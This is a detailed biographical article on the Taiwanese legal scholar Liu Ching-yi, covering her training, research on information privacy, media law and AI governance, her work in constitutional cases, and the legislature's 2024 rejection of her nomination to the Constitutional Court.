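# Liu Ching-yi (劉靜怡): Taiwanese scholar of information law, privacy and media law

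## Education and academic career

Liu Ching-yi (劉靜怡) is a Taiwanese legal scholar and a professor at National Taiwan University in Taipei. Her main subject is information law, which governs how information is collected, used, published and controlled. It covers privacy and data protection, access to government records, and online speech. Liu entered the field early, finishing a doctorate on internet regulation in 1997. Since then she has taught information law, reviewed research in the field, and appeared as counsel and as an expert in constitutional cases about it. She has also served on government committees concerned with regulating personal data and online speech in Taiwan. More recently, she has served as an expert for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body.

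Much of her work concerns information privacy, the right to decide whether, how and to whom to disclose one's personal data, and to control what others then do with it. This right goes beyond secrecy because it still applies after disclosure. A patient who gives her medical history to a hospital can still object if a government agency passes it on to researchers. Taiwan's constitution does not list this right, but the Constitutional Court has read it into a general clause protecting unlisted freedoms, so its scope depends heavily on the court's decisions.

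That court has up to fifteen justices, whom the president nominates and the legislature approves. Petitioners can be a person who has lost in the ordinary courts, a judge who doubts that the statute in a pending case is constitutional, a high state body, or a quarter of the legislators. The justices decide whether the law is constitutional and do not retry the dispute. If the law is unconstitutional, they can void it at once or give the legislature a deadline to replace it. They may appoint an expert who represents neither side to give an opinion, and outsiders may submit friend-of-the-court briefs. The court published its rulings as numbered interpretations until the end of 2021. Since 2022 it has issued judgments, and it can now also overturn an ordinary court's final decision on constitutional grounds.

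Taiwan's president unsuccessfully nominated Liu to this court in 2024, and the nomination produced the two fullest accounts of her career. The Presidential Office's official curriculum vitae, *劉靜怡簡歷* (2024), supplies most of the dates below. Liu's personal statement of 30 August 2024, *劉靜怡自傳* (2024), is the main source for her motives. As a candidate, she wrote it for readers who would vote on her nomination, and she presents her past as preparation for the bench. Her stated motives are therefore less reliable than the dates, though the other records contradict neither.

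### Training in Taiwan and the United States

Liu studied at National Taiwan University from 1985 to 1989, earning her first law degree. In 1990 she entered the public-law group of its graduate law institute. Public law includes constitutional and administrative law. Liu recalls that the group was small and that several of its young professors had only recently returned to Taiwan. These professors taught her the tightly ordered system of German public law and also made her curious about American public law. Her supervisor, Lin Tzu-yi, a scholar of free speech who later became a justice, encouraged her to work on freedom of expression, the press and communications policy.

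As a student assistant, Liu also worked on research for a draft Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out how government agencies must make decisions, under Weng Yueh-sheng and other public-law professors. While writing her master's thesis, she spent almost a year at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, as a part-time assistant to the legal scholar Tang Te-tsung, according to *法律所與我*, her essay for the tenth anniversary of the academy's law institute. The institute did not yet exist when she worked there; its forerunner was a section of a social science institute.

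According to the Presidential Office, Liu passed the state examination for judges and prosecutors in 1990 and the Ministry of Education's examination for government-funded study abroad in 1992. She says she gave up the chance of a judicial career to study abroad. She had learned Japanese and German, the languages Taiwanese public lawyers usually read, but she had decided to study in the United States and was already relying mainly on sources in English. Her master's thesis, completed in June 1993, used law and economics to examine exclusive districts for cable television companies, a question then before the legislature.

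Scholars of law and economics judge legal rules by their effects. If a statute gives one cable company exclusive rights to a district, a traditional lawyer asks what the statute means and whether it is constitutional. An economic analyst asks whether a second company would waste money by laying another cable down the same street, how far a sole supplier would raise its price, and whether a regulator could hold that price down more cheaply than competition would. The analyst then compares the total costs and gains under each arrangement.

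Much of this goes back to Ronald Coase, an economist at the University of Chicago's law school. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would trade legal rights until each right reached whoever valued it most, regardless of who held it first. Because bargaining does cost something, the initial holder matters, and lawyers have to compare imperfect arrangements. A standing objection is that this method measures value by willingness to pay, so a poor person's liberty or dignity may count for very little.

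Liu left Taiwan on a government scholarship in the autumn of 1993 and spent her first year in the United States at Harvard Law School, where she took an LL.M., a master's degree in law. She studied constitutional law and human rights and wrote a thesis under Henry Steiner, a leading scholar of international human rights. Liu describes the year as a considerable shock. She writes that Steiner's supervision let her look at human rights from outside traditional legal study.

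Liu then went to the University of Chicago, the school best known for law and economics, to pursue her interest in that field. She completed a second LL.M. there in June 1995, taking courses in American constitutional and administrative law as well as the core economic ones. She then began a J.S.D., the American research doctorate in law, under Lawrence Lessig, at the time a young professor and one of the first American scholars of internet law. The Presidential Office gives the dissertation's title as *The Regulation of Cyberspace: Computer Technology, Law, and Self-Regulation on the Internet* and dates the degree to March 1997, less than two years after she began it. The Chiang Ching-kuo Foundation, which funds research on Taiwan and China, had given her a dissertation fellowship the year before.

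Liu says that few people were writing doctorates on such a subject at the time. She calls Lessig her teacher and friend for more than twenty years, and a model for her in his scholarship and political activism. She also writes warmly of Steiner and Lin Tzu-yi, but does not describe either in similar terms.

This training set her somewhat apart in Taiwan, where legal theory and practice have drawn mostly on Germany and Japan, both civil-law countries. Civil-law lawyers start from a code and a system of connected concepts, and decide a case by working out where it fits in that system. American law schools start from decided cases, teach by questioning, and more readily use economics or political theory to judge whether a rule is good. The difference is one of emphasis, since German courts also weigh consequences and American lawyers also read statutes closely. Still, a scholar trained in one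 approach can find that colleagues trained in the other do not accept her arguments as legal arguments.

Liu says she owes a good deal to her early training in Taiwan, and that her years in the United States left her with a habit of asking how common-law theories could support a useful conversation with colleagues from the civil-law world. She adds that her two American supervisors kept telling her to practise asking questions and to approach disputes with a warm heart but a cool head. She does not explain more directly how she reconciles her studies in human rights with those in law and economics.

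### University posts

Liu began teaching in the autumn of 1997 at Tamkang University, where she was an assistant professor of mass communication for one year and of information and communication for the next. In August 1999 she moved to the Graduate Institute of Industrial Economics at National Central University, which promoted her to associate professor in 2002. Liu writes that she taught the law courses there, applied American theories of regulation to particular industries, and discussed the two disciplines of law and economics with colleagues and students almost daily.

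She joined National Taiwan University in August 2004 as an associate professor, jointly appointed to the Graduate Institute of National Development and the Graduate Institute of Journalism, and became a full professor on 1 August 2011.

In a 2020 proposal for a course on media law and ethics, *國立臺灣大學新開課程開授申請表*, Liu listed herself as a full-time professor at National Taiwan University's Graduate Institute of National Development. The form was for review by the College of Social Sciences, and a notice of a vacant post also lists the institute under that college (National Taiwan University, 2025). ICANNWiki's *Ching-Yi Liu* calls her a professor of law, which is a fair description of her subject but misleading about her department. The institute offered the course jointly with the Graduate Institute of Journalism, for a class of up to 25.

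Unlike a law faculty, the Graduate Institute of National Development treats law as one discipline among many. In its journal's call for papers, the institute puts political science, international relations and public policy first, and also invites work in law, economics, sociology and Chinese studies. Liu has nevertheless kept close ties with the College of Law. She has served as an editor of the *NTU Law Journal*. She also examined at least one master's thesis at the law institute, that of the future legislator Puma Shen in about 2007, according to Lin (2026) in *沈伯洋20年前放棄美高薪*, published by the news site Newtalk.

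Liu became director of the Graduate Institute of National Development on 1 August 2022 and still held the post in August 2024, according to the Presidential Office. Whether she holds it at the end of 2026 is uncertain. On 30 November 2026, Lin confirmed that Liu was a professor at the institute and mentioned no other title, but reporters often leave out administrative posts, so this is weak evidence that she has stepped down. The institute's home page does not name a director.

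In 2020, Academia Sinica made Liu a joint research fellow at its law institute and its Research Center for Information Technology Innovation. This was her first formal post in an institute devoted to law, after more than two decades in departments of communication, economics and social science. The Presidential Office lists both appointments, and Liu confirms them in her anniversary essay, where she says she had been working with the law institute's members since its preparatory office opened in 2004.

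She has returned to Harvard several times as a visitor. According to the Presidential Office, she was a faculty-level fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society on an exchange place for 2012 from an alliance of Taiwanese universities and a Fulbright senior scholar grant for 2012–13. From August 2015 to February 2016 she was at the Fairbank Center, which studies China. Her own university gave her its outstanding teaching award for the 2008–09 academic year and a lesser teaching prize for 2018–19. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council gave her its Outstanding Research Award for 2023.

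### Research funding and digital archives

Liu has also helped decide which legal research Taiwan funds. The National Science and Technology Council, called the Ministry of Science and Technology until 2022, is Taiwan's main public funder of academic research. It appoints convenors for each discipline, who help plan the field's direction and organise the review of proposals. Liu states that she was co-convenor for law for two terms, from 2015 to 2020, and convenor from 2021 to 2023.

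The official curriculum vitae gives only one year for each role, 2015 and 2023. In the anniversary essay, written in about 2021, Liu already describes herself as the current convenor after six years as co-convenor. Both accounts are her own, but she wrote the essay well before her nomination, when she had no vote to win.

She held the position for nine years, which in a small academic community gave her a view of nearly everyone's research plans. In the same essay, she draws on this experience to judge that almost all the members of Academia Sinica's law institute were mainstays of their fields, though the essay appeared in an anniversary volume, where harsher judgements would be unlikely. It is hard to establish how she used the position, because she describes the duties in general terms and gives no example of research she promoted or a practice she changed. In 2023, however, she published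 an article on the difficulties facing the council's law section. From 2021 she also convened a working group on legal questions within one of the council's AI research programmes.

Liu writes that from 2007 to 2013 she convened one branch of the national digital archives and e-learning programme, a government project to digitise Taiwan's cultural and scholarly collections and build teaching materials from them. Her branch was responsible for getting academics and the wider public to use the results. The Presidential Office leaves this role out of its long list of her public positions, so the dates and description come from her own account. She says the work taught her how far access to digital resources and knowledge affects a person's basic rights and chances in life. Consistent with that account, she published two long articles in 2011, one on Creative Commons, the licences by which authors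 let others reuse their work, and one on open access to American law journals.

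## Research and teaching on privacy, the internet and the media

Liu wrote both of her theses on the regulation of communications networks, the first on cable television and the second on the internet. The title of the second names computer technology and self-regulation alongside law as ways of keeping order. Her later articles on privacy continue to compare these approaches and add the market.

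That comparison includes technology because Lessig, her doctoral supervisor, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software design regulates people much as law does. A law against reading other people's email works by threatening punishment, while a password stops most intruders outright. Websites can also set rules without legislation, for example by requiring real names or allowing pseudonyms. Lessig counted this "code" as one of four forces that shape behaviour, along with law, social norms and prices. He added that governments can use code too, by telling companies how to design their products.

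Liu adopts the idea in *網路社會的資訊隱私權保護* (2001), an article on privacy in the network society. She writes that people should not accept any technology as fate, since they can redesign it, and that the law can give them incentives to do so. In a longer article on the same subject, *網際網路時代的資訊使用與隱私權保護規範*, she cites Lessig's book and the American scholar Joel Reidenberg for the point that technical choices set rules for privacy. She does not expect code to replace law, because technical protection needs legislation and enforcement behind it. She also writes that when a government regulates by prescribing technology, somebody has to hold it to account, which she calls perhaps the ultimate issue for internet law.

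### Privacy and the price of consent

Liu was publishing on online privacy by 1997, with one article on cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors, and another on computer networks and personal privacy. A longer, undated article probably dates from 2002–2004, because Liu signs it as an associate professor at National Central University. In it she compares a cookie to the stamps in a passport, which show where the traveller has been. She worries more about the profiles that companies assemble from many such traces. A profile may reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and a company may sell it to an insurer or an employer, yet the person has no part in compiling it.

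Her objection starts from the idea of privacy as control, which she takes from Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor. People restrict what they say and do when they know others are watching. Control over personal data also lets them decide how they appear to others, and so what relationships they form. Liu adds that the old "right to be let alone" should include freedom from being shaped by profiles one never chose. She therefore questions the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no privacy claim over what they voluntarily reveal. Almost everything people do online is voluntary in that sense, even when they don't know which databases are recording it.

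In the 2001 article, Liu argues that weak privacy protection is economically inefficient, although defenders of data collection often say that privacy must give way to efficiency. Weak protection distorts behaviour, for instance when people avoid shopping online. It also encourages firms to pick out the most profitable customers, which benefits those firms but raises costs for users as a whole. She has little faith in self-regulation, because the misuse of data harms individuals rather than the firms that write the rules. She also doubts that posted privacy policies help much, since few people have time to read them, users cannot negotiate the terms, and most accept the default.

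An invented example shows why it matters who bears the cost of consent. Suppose a website can earn 50 cents from a visitor's browsing record. Anna values keeping hers private at 2 dollars, and Ben values his privacy at 10 cents, so the best outcome is for the site to have Ben's record but not Anna's. If the site may collect records until visitors object, Anna has to find the policy, read it and opt out. If that takes 3 dollars' worth of her time, she will give up and lose 2 dollars while the site gains 50 cents. If the site must instead ask first, at a cost of 5 cents per visitor, it can offer Ben 20 cents and still profit, while Anna refuses.

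Compensating people afterwards would not solve this problem. If a court set compensation for each record at the harm to a reasonable person, say 40 cents, the site would take both records, pay the compensation and keep 10 cents on each. Anna would still be 1.60 dollars worse off. Liu therefore prefers to give people a property right in their data, so that a company must agree on a price with them before taking it. This rule protects people who value privacy more than average and lets those who value it less sell their data.

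Bargaining with every website would take too long, so Liu pairs the property right with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a technical standard then under development at the World Wide Web Consortium. Users would set their preferences once, and their browsers would negotiate with each site. Liu closely follows Lessig here, who had proposed much the same combination in *Code*.

She then raises several objections to the plan. Even automated bargaining might cost more than a uniform government rule and give careless users less protection. A credit-rating agency has few competitors, so a customer who refuses its terms may be unable to get a loan. Companies might charge extra for privacy, leaving poorer people with less of it. Firms can already get nearly everyone's data for almost nothing, so they have no reason to pay more to people who care more about privacy.

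Critics on the left also object to putting privacy on the market. Liu agrees that nobody should sell constitutional protections to the highest bidder, but doubts that this rules out trading data for money or services. She also notes, however, that the law forbids some bargains even when both parties are willing. A landlord cannot offer a lower rent for an uninhabitable flat, and a manufacturer cannot take five dollars off a toaster in return for a promise not to sue over injuries. She leaves open whether trading personal data is like the toaster bargain. If it is, even perfectly informed consent would not be enough. She calls the model a preliminary attempt and insists that legal protection and government supervision are still necessary.

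The consortium adopted P3P, the technical half of the plan, in 2002, but few websites made serious use of it, and the consortium declared it obsolete in 2018. This fits Liu's warning that companies have little incentive to offer such tools. Without P3P, the property right would still involve the bargaining costs that P3P was supposed to remove.

The longer article relies less on property and more on legislation. Liu argues that the law should forbid companies from using data for other purposes unless the person opts in. She also warns against a badly designed safe harbour, a rule that protects firms from liability if they meet certain conditions. If posting a long privacy policy is enough to qualify, she argues, no firm will pay for technology that gives users a real choice, so the safe harbour should reward firms for using that technology. She sharply criticises Taiwan's data protection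 statute of the time, saying that it had too many public-interest exceptions, that hardly anyone had invoked it, and that businesses obtained "consent" through lengthy forms.

Liu compares foreign approaches to privacy law but does not simply recommend the European model. The European Union's 1995 directive treated control over personal data as a right, but it took more than five years to produce, and she thought national legislation might take as long again. The directive also required member states to block data transfers to countries without adequate protection, which raised the question whether privacy law could serve as disguised protectionism. Liu thought the World Trade Organization was a suitable body to guard against this. She had discussed the same dispute in a 2002 article on privacy and international trade rules.

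Liu then published two teaching articles, the second and third lectures in a series on privacy. The 2006 article covers privacy and the exercise of state power, focusing on due process and autonomy, and the 2007 article covers privacy in the digital information society. Taiwan later replaced its data protection statute, but Liu was still dissatisfied. In the title of her 2011 article on the new act, she described it as legislation that hardly counts as progress.

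### Government records, speech and the press

Liu has also written on public access to government-held information. Her 2002 article analyses the American electronic freedom of information law of 1996, which extended the right to request federal records to electronic ones and required agencies to put frequently requested records online. In 2015 she published a study of Article 18 of Taiwan's freedom of information law, which lists the grounds on which an agency may withhold a record.

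In her 2020 course on media law and ethics, she presents access to records as part of press freedom and assigns the 2015 study as required reading. Her own articles are required in eight of the fourteen weeks with assigned texts, so the course also shows how she organizes her work on the media. It opens with an essay on press freedom by Lin Tzu-yi, her former supervisor, and then covers prior restraint, in which the state blocks material before publication. It next turns to the rights that reporters may infringe, with separate weeks on newsgathering, privacy, data protection and defamation.

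The second half deals more with the conditions under which journalists work. Students discuss whether reporters may refuse to reveal their sources, how much of the media one owner should control, and how the market position of digital platforms affects democracy. One week covers "internal press freedom", the independence of editors and reporters from their own employer. The course covers how the state can threaten journalism through censorship or secrecy, but also how owners and platforms can threaten it and how regulating them may protect it. Ethics gets less attention than the course title suggests. Only one reading is plainly about codes of ethics, and it is optional.

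Liu's main articles on these subjects examine American law. They cover reporters' privilege (2009), media ownership (2011) and net neutrality (2012), the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. The last two are more than eighty pages each, and both consider a form of economic regulation together with freedom of speech. This combination is awkward in the United States because supporters of ownership limits and net neutrality say these rules give the public access to more voices, while companies reply that the state is interfering with their own right to speak.

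She returned to regulation by design in a 2016 article with Jyh-An Lee on China's real-name registration rules and the decline of online anonymity there. Other articles compare the oversight of communications surveillance in Europe and America and consider the international effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One of her longest articles, from 2019, is outside information law and concerns conflicts of interest when American biomedical researchers transfer technology to industry.

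### From information law to AI

Liu's seminar on information law and policy changed considerably between its autumn 2014 and spring 2018 syllabuses. The 2014 course began with four weeks on the concept of privacy, followed by three on big data and surveillance, three on open access to research, four on the American telecommunications industry and three on the internet and democracy. Liu explained that the seminar covered intellectual property because of its effects on privacy and speech. She had raised a similar concern in her earlier writing, that systems for enforcing copyright can record what people read and for how long.

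By 2018 Liu had dropped open access and telecommunications from the course. Three weeks covered *The Black Box Society*, a book by the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale about the secret algorithms that control money and information. Seven weeks covered AI, starting with general approaches to regulation and moving on to liability for self-driving cars, predictive policing, and whether machine output counts as protected speech. The stated aim of the course did not change, and Liu kept the 2014 readings on big data and on the constitution in a surveillance state.

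Liu edited a book on legal issues in AI in 2018. In 2020 she listed a forthcoming article with Pasquale on fundamental defects in social credit scoring, in which the state rates people's conduct. In June 2020 she contributed a chapter on legal approaches to AI governance to *法律思維與制度的智慧轉型*, a collection edited by Lee Chien-liang of Academia Sinica. Angle Publishing describes the series as basic research on how AI affects each field of law.

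Liu had given a talk with the same title as the chapter in April 2019. The 2019 report of Lee's research group on AI and law includes minutes of the talk, though the chapter may differ in detail. She began by saying that people come to depend on a system's advice because they are lazy and often lack expertise. Her example was a tool that identifies a snake from a photograph and explains how venomous it is and what to do. She asked what responsibility the tool's developer bears.

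She then discussed the claim, which she attributed to technology companies such as Google and Facebook, that AI may come to make better moral and even legal judgements than people. Engineers could give a system general principles, but people do not agree on which ones. They could instead train it on decided cases, much as common-law judges learn from precedent, but it might then repeat the courts' old prejudices. Its reading of a law might also fit the text without morally justifying the result. She did not think transparency was an easy remedy either. Algorithms keep changing, and people may not be able to understand how they work, so the right to an explanation that many find in the GDPR would be hard to honour in practice.

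Liu judged in 2019 that machine learning could not yet handle complex government regulation, because officials have to understand a rule's purpose, which prediction alone does not provide. Courts might also hold that an agency using it had unlawfully delegated its power. She asked whether people should have a right to exit from AI decisions, or whether agencies should need their consent beforehand. Her question extends her earlier preference for opt-in to the state, and it raises a problem she had described in 2001, that a choice is worth little when refusing is burdensome. For example, most applicants will accept an AI decision if a human one takes months.

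For private companies, she drew on the American constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, who would treat firms holding personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those a doctor owes a patient. Firms would also have a public duty not to make other people bear the harm their algorithms cause. Liu also discussed regulating algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, sorting them by performance, predictability and how well people can explain them, and requiring approval before some reach the market. One participant thought this might be the right approach, because lawyers should assess the risks of particular uses rather than treat AI as a single thing. But approval before sale works best for products that stay the same afterwards, and Liu had just stressed that algorithms change.

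## Constitutional cases, public office and the rejected court nomination

Liu has also worked on privacy and press freedom in the Constitutional Court. Her personal statement lists three cases as counsel, four as a court-appointed expert and one friend-of-the-court brief. Her arguments as counsel may not match her own views, because she had to make the best case for one side, but she could speak for herself as an expert or in the brief.

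### Fingerprints for identity cards

Taiwan planned to start issuing new identity cards on 1 July 2005. Under the Household Registration Act, applicants aged 14 or over had to give fingerprints for the state to keep, and anyone who refused would not get a card. Eighty-five legislators challenged these rules. The first named was Lai Ching-te, who as president nominated Liu to the court nineteen years later.

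Liu says she was counsel in the case but does not name her client. She probably acted for the legislators who brought the petition, since the Taiwan Association for Human Rights supported it and she was then on the association's executive committee. The association's 2024 statement on the vote that ended her nomination, *All Justice Nominees Rejected*, lists the case among those the association assisted.

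On 10 June 2005, in Interpretation 599, the court suspended the fingerprint rules for up to six months while it considered the case. It told officials to keep issuing the old cards or find another solution, so that people could still prove who they were.

Justice Cheng Chung-mo summarised both sides' arguments in a concurring opinion, *釋字第603號解釋協同意見書*. The legislators argued that the act was too unclear and that fingerprinting everyone was disproportionate. They also objected to requiring fingerprints for an identity card. The Cabinet defended the rules and argued that the legislators had no standing to petition because the legislature had not applied the act in its own work.

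A restriction on a right is proportionate if it helps to achieve a legitimate aim, restricts the right no more than necessary, and brings a benefit that justifies the harm. The justices apply this test more or less strictly depending on what is at stake. For fingerprints they chose an intermediate standard, which requires the state to have an important public purpose and to use relatively mild means closely connected to it.

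In Interpretation 603, issued on 28 September 2005, the court ruled the fingerprint rules unconstitutional. It reasoned that people need an identity card to exercise other rights, so withholding it amounted to compulsion. It also found that the act's failure to state a purpose for taking fingerprints was a constitutional defect in itself. Possible purposes, such as preventing forgery and identifying lost dementia patients or unknown bodies, did not in the court's view justify so drastic a measure.

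The ruling did not forbid fingerprint databases altogether. Justice Lin Tzu-yi, Liu's former thesis supervisor, set out the conditions for a future one in his concurrence. The legislature would have to state the purpose, keep the collection proportionate, ban other uses, and require up-to-date technical and organisational safeguards.

Justice Yu Hsueh-ming disagreed with the result, arguing in *釋字第603號解釋部分協同部分不同意見書* that fingerprints have nothing to do with privacy and identify people more accurately than names or photographs. He thought the majority had exaggerated the risks and wrongly left public security out of the act's purposes. He would have kept the rules, as long as officials gave people who refused some equivalent proof of identity.

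The petitioners got the result they wanted, but Liu does not say which arguments she contributed. She was also counsel in the case that led to Interpretation 613, in which the court held that the rules for choosing the communications regulator's members took away almost all of the Cabinet's power over appointments.

### Following people for news

In the case behind Interpretation 689, Liu was on the other side of a privacy dispute. Police had fined Wang Wei-po, a reporter, for following a celebrity. The Social Order Maintenance Act allowed a fine of up to NT$3,000, or a reprimand, for anyone who followed another person without a justifiable reason and ignored a request to stop. Lawyers for the Ministry of the Interior said that Wang had followed the celebrity for two months, including waiting outside the celebrity's home, and that the celebrity had sent three formal letters of complaint.

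The transcript of the hearing on 16 June 2011 names Liu as one of Wang's three counsel. The others were the legal scholar Lin Ming-hsin and Yu Po-hsiang, a lawyer who later became a justice. Liu pointed out that this was the court's first oral hearing on a petition from an individual. State bodies or political parties had brought the cases in all seven earlier hearings.

Liu argued that press freedom must cover gathering and checking news as well as publishing it. Otherwise, the state could let newspapers print freely but prevent them from obtaining anything to report. She cited Interpretation 613, in which the court had said that free speech includes the freedom to obtain information. She also relied on an earlier defamation ruling that protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe what they publish. She argued that if the law expects reporters to check their facts, it should not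 punish them for trying.

She did not think this protection should depend on whether a story served the public interest, because that standard was too vague and reporters often cannot know whether a story is true or important until they investigate it.

Her other main objection was that the law treated very different cases alike. It did not distinguish between reporters and other people, officials and private individuals, or public and private places, and it ignored how often or aggressively someone followed another person. Liu thought privacy carried less weight in public places and for public figures. She wanted journalists' professional bodies to regulate ordinary conduct, and the courts rather than the police to settle disputes.

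The ministry's representative replied that the law was hardly severe, and that fining powerful media companies NT$3,000 was like shooting at Godzilla with a slingshot. Another of the ministry's lawyers, Chen Ching-hsiu, used Interpretation 603 against Liu's side. He said that someone eating in a small restaurant may be visible to five or six strangers, but a newspaper photograph shows the scene to thousands.

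Chen's argument resembles Liu's own warnings about online profiles. A reporter who follows someone for two months could compile a similar profile without entering a private place. Liu was speaking for a client, however, and in a brief filed after the hearing, she and her co-counsel accepted that the state could restrict following once it amounted to stalking that endangered or frightened the target.

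The court upheld the law in July 2011, though it accepted that applying it to journalists could infringe press freedom, as Legis-pedia, a Taiwanese legal education site, notes. The justices agreed with Liu that the constitution protects newsgathering. A reporter therefore has a justifiable reason to follow someone if there are grounds to think the matter is newsworthy and of public concern, and if following them is not intolerable by ordinary social standards. This brought back the public-interest test Liu had opposed. The court also held that people can reasonably expect some privacy in public places.

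### The health insurance database

In later cases the court appointed Liu as an expert. She gave opinions on public pension reform (Interpretation 781) and, on 30 June 2020, on the recovery of improperly obtained party assets (Interpretation 793). In November 2021 she advised on compulsory blood tests for drivers suspected of drinking, and the court struck down the rule on these tests in its first judgment of 2022.

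Her next case, on health insurance records, was closest to her research. Taiwan has had compulsory national health insurance since 1995. To claim payment, hospitals and clinics send the National Health Insurance Administration details of diagnoses, prescriptions and treatment. The administration had the National Health Research Institutes build a database from these records, and researchers could use the database from 2000. The administration also passed records to a data centre at the health ministry, which opened its collection to outside users in 2011.

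In 2012 seven people wrote to the administration refusing to let third parties use their records for anything except insurance. The administration turned them down. They sued, lost in the administrative courts and petitioned the Constitutional Court in December 2017.

Liu represented neither side, and she declared in her written opinion that she had taken no payment and had not worked with the parties. She also disclosed her twenty years on the executive committee of the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, and said that two of the petitioners had worked in its secretariat and a third still did. The association counts the case among those it assisted.

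Her slides for the hearing on 26 April 2022, *會台字第13769號憲法訴訟諮詢意見*, show that she thought the existing rules were plainly unconstitutional and that this was not a hard case. She wanted the justices to apply stricter review than they had to fingerprinting, as they had just done in the blood-test case.

The Constitutional Court applied the strict standard in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決*, issued on 12 August 2022. The justices explained that health records can reveal more than fingerprints do. The clinics people visit may show where they live and travel, and their medical histories may reveal domestic violence, sexual assault or family disease.

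But the majority upheld the exemption in the Personal Data Protection Act that lets public bodies and research institutions use health data without consent for medical and health research when the data "cannot identify the particular person". Liu called this phrase hard to understand and contradictory. If nobody could trace a record to a patient, it would no longer be personal data and would not need an exemption. The court read the phrase to mean that the data must not identify anyone directly, even if someone with additional information might work out who the patient was. Fourteen of the fifteen justices found the phrase clear enough on that reading.

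The justices were more divided over proportionality, upholding the exemption by ten votes to five. Liu had argued that "academic research" was too broad a purpose to justify using people's records without their consent or any chance to withdraw. She said it was hard to imagine a more serious restriction of their rights. The majority replied that medical research serves an especially important public interest. It also found that complete anonymisation would stop researchers from comparing the variables they need to study disease.

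Liu had more success with her objections to the rest of the system. She had argued that the National Health Insurance Act did not say whether or how officials could reuse patients' records. All fifteen justices agreed that the law had to specify who could store, share and use the data, for what purposes and under what supervision. Twelve also held that patients must be able to ask for their records to be withdrawn from such uses, although the legislature could allow exceptions. Nine found the lack of independent data protection oversight constitutionally doubtful.

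The court gave the authorities three years to change the law. If they did not provide for withdrawal in that time, patients could demand that the secondary use of their records stop. Liu had recommended a stronger protection, "dynamic consent", which lets people give, refuse and change their permission as new uses arise. Under the judgment, researchers may use a record until the patient objects. Liu had criticised this kind of opt-out in her work on online consent.

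It is hard to tell how much Liu Ching-yi influenced the outcome, because other experts made similar points. Liu Ting-chi, in *憲法法庭會台字第13769號專家諮詢意見*, also called for strict review and thought that the insurance act lacked the necessary rules. Li Ning-hsiu's opinion was closer to the final judgment. Li thought it hard to call the research exemption itself unconstitutional, but argued that such a general provision could not properly govern a national health database.

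Justice Hsieh Ming-yang agreed with Liu on more points than the majority did. He was the only justice to find the exemption too unclear, and he also voted against it on proportionality. He criticised the majority in his partial dissent, *憲法法庭111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書*, for reviewing too little of the data protection act.

### Public office and the human rights association

Liu has served on the Cabinet's Consumer Protection Commission and on the Central Election Commission, which runs elections and referendums. Her personal statement places both posts within the past two decades or so but gives no dates. She has also sat on government committees that review regulations, hear administrative appeals and promote gender equality.

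She was involved for longer with the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, serving on its executive committee from March 1999 to March 2019 and as its elected chair from March 2007 to March 2009, according to her disclosure in the health database case. In her nominee statement, Liu mentions taking part in constitutional petitions by human rights groups but does not name the association or say that she led it.

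### Nomination and hearing

At the end of August 2024, President Lai nominated seven people, including Liu, to replace justices whose terms would end on 31 October. His Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had lost its majority in the legislature, and the Chinese Nationalist Party (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) together had enough votes to block any nominee.

Two constitutional rulings made the nominations more contentious. On 20 September the court upheld the death penalty for the most serious intentional killings, subject to strict procedural safeguards. Liu had submitted a friend-of-the-court brief in that case. Then, in Judgment 9 of 2024, the court struck down much of a law that the KMT and TPP had passed to expand the legislature's powers. Among other things, the law required the president to answer legislators' questions and made contempt of the legislature a crime.

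At her hearing on 12 December, a TPP legislator asked Liu about the death penalty. She recommended that Taiwan move towards abolishing it and said she regretted the September ruling, according to TVBS News' *Nominee* (2024), which misprints her name as Liu Yi-ching. She said the state should protect victims and their families rather than continue a cycle of violence. She thought the state had done too little to comfort families and include them in legal proceedings.

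According to the TPP, she also said that the ruling on legislative powers left "room for improvement". This mild criticism does not show that she thought the law was constitutional, but it set her apart from Chang Wen-chen, Lai's nominee for president of the court, who had argued before the justices in August that the law was unconstitutional.

### The vote

The legislature rejected all seven nominees on 24 December 2024. Each needed 57 votes in the 113-seat chamber. Liu received 8 votes in favour and 105 against, while the other six each received 51 in favour and 62 against, the Taipei Times reported. The totals follow from how the parties voted:

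| Bloc | Votes | Liu | Each of the other six |
|---|---:|---|---|
| DPP | 51 | Against | For |
| KMT and allies | 54 | Against | Against |
| TPP | 8 | For | Against |
| **Total for–against** | **113** | **8–105** | **51–62** |

Liu was therefore the only nominee the DPP could have helped confirm. Its 51 votes and the TPP's eight would have made 59, two more than she needed. But the TPP might have voted differently if its support could have put her on the court.

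Ker Chien-ming, the DPP's caucus whip, said his colleagues had unanimously decided to oppose Liu because she had insulted DPP legislators. He also said she had called former president Tsai Ing-wen and former premier Su Tseng-chang corrupt. The journalist Brian Hioe reports in the online magazine *New Bloom* that Ker also accused her of suggesting that Tsai's doctoral dissertation was fake. Neither report quotes Liu's original remarks, so they do not show whether Ker described them fairly.

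According to a Taipei Times report from the day of the vote, the TPP gave a different explanation, saying that the DPP had turned against Liu because of her comment on the legislative powers ruling. The TPP also praised her willingness to take nonpartisan positions. It had supported the law that the court struck down, so it had an obvious reason to present her rejection as punishment for criticising the ruling.

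The Taiwan Association for Human Rights supports part of Ker's account. It says that the DPP caucus justified its vote at a press conference by citing Liu's past criticisms of the party. One was a remark at her hearing about the DPP legislator Wang Yi-chuan, who had claimed on a talk show that phone-signal data could show the ages of protesters outside the legislature. The association considered this a reasonable criticism of a possible misuse of personal data and accused the DPP of putting party loyalty ahead of professional merit. Liu once led the association, so its account may favour her, though it also criticised the KMT and TPP for how they treated the nominees.

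Liu's views on the death penalty probably did not decide the outcome. The KMT pressed nominees on the subject, but it also rejected the one nominee who supported capital punishment. The TPP voted for Liu even though she openly favoured abolition.

Hioe speculates that Ker may have wanted to show Lai that he controlled the party's legislators. Ker did telephone Lai on the morning of the vote to say that the caucus would make its own decision. Lai's office later said that he deeply regretted the overall result but respected the caucus's autonomy. According to Hioe, Liu had been respected among the DPP and its allies and reacted strongly against Ker on social media, but Hioe does not quote her posts.

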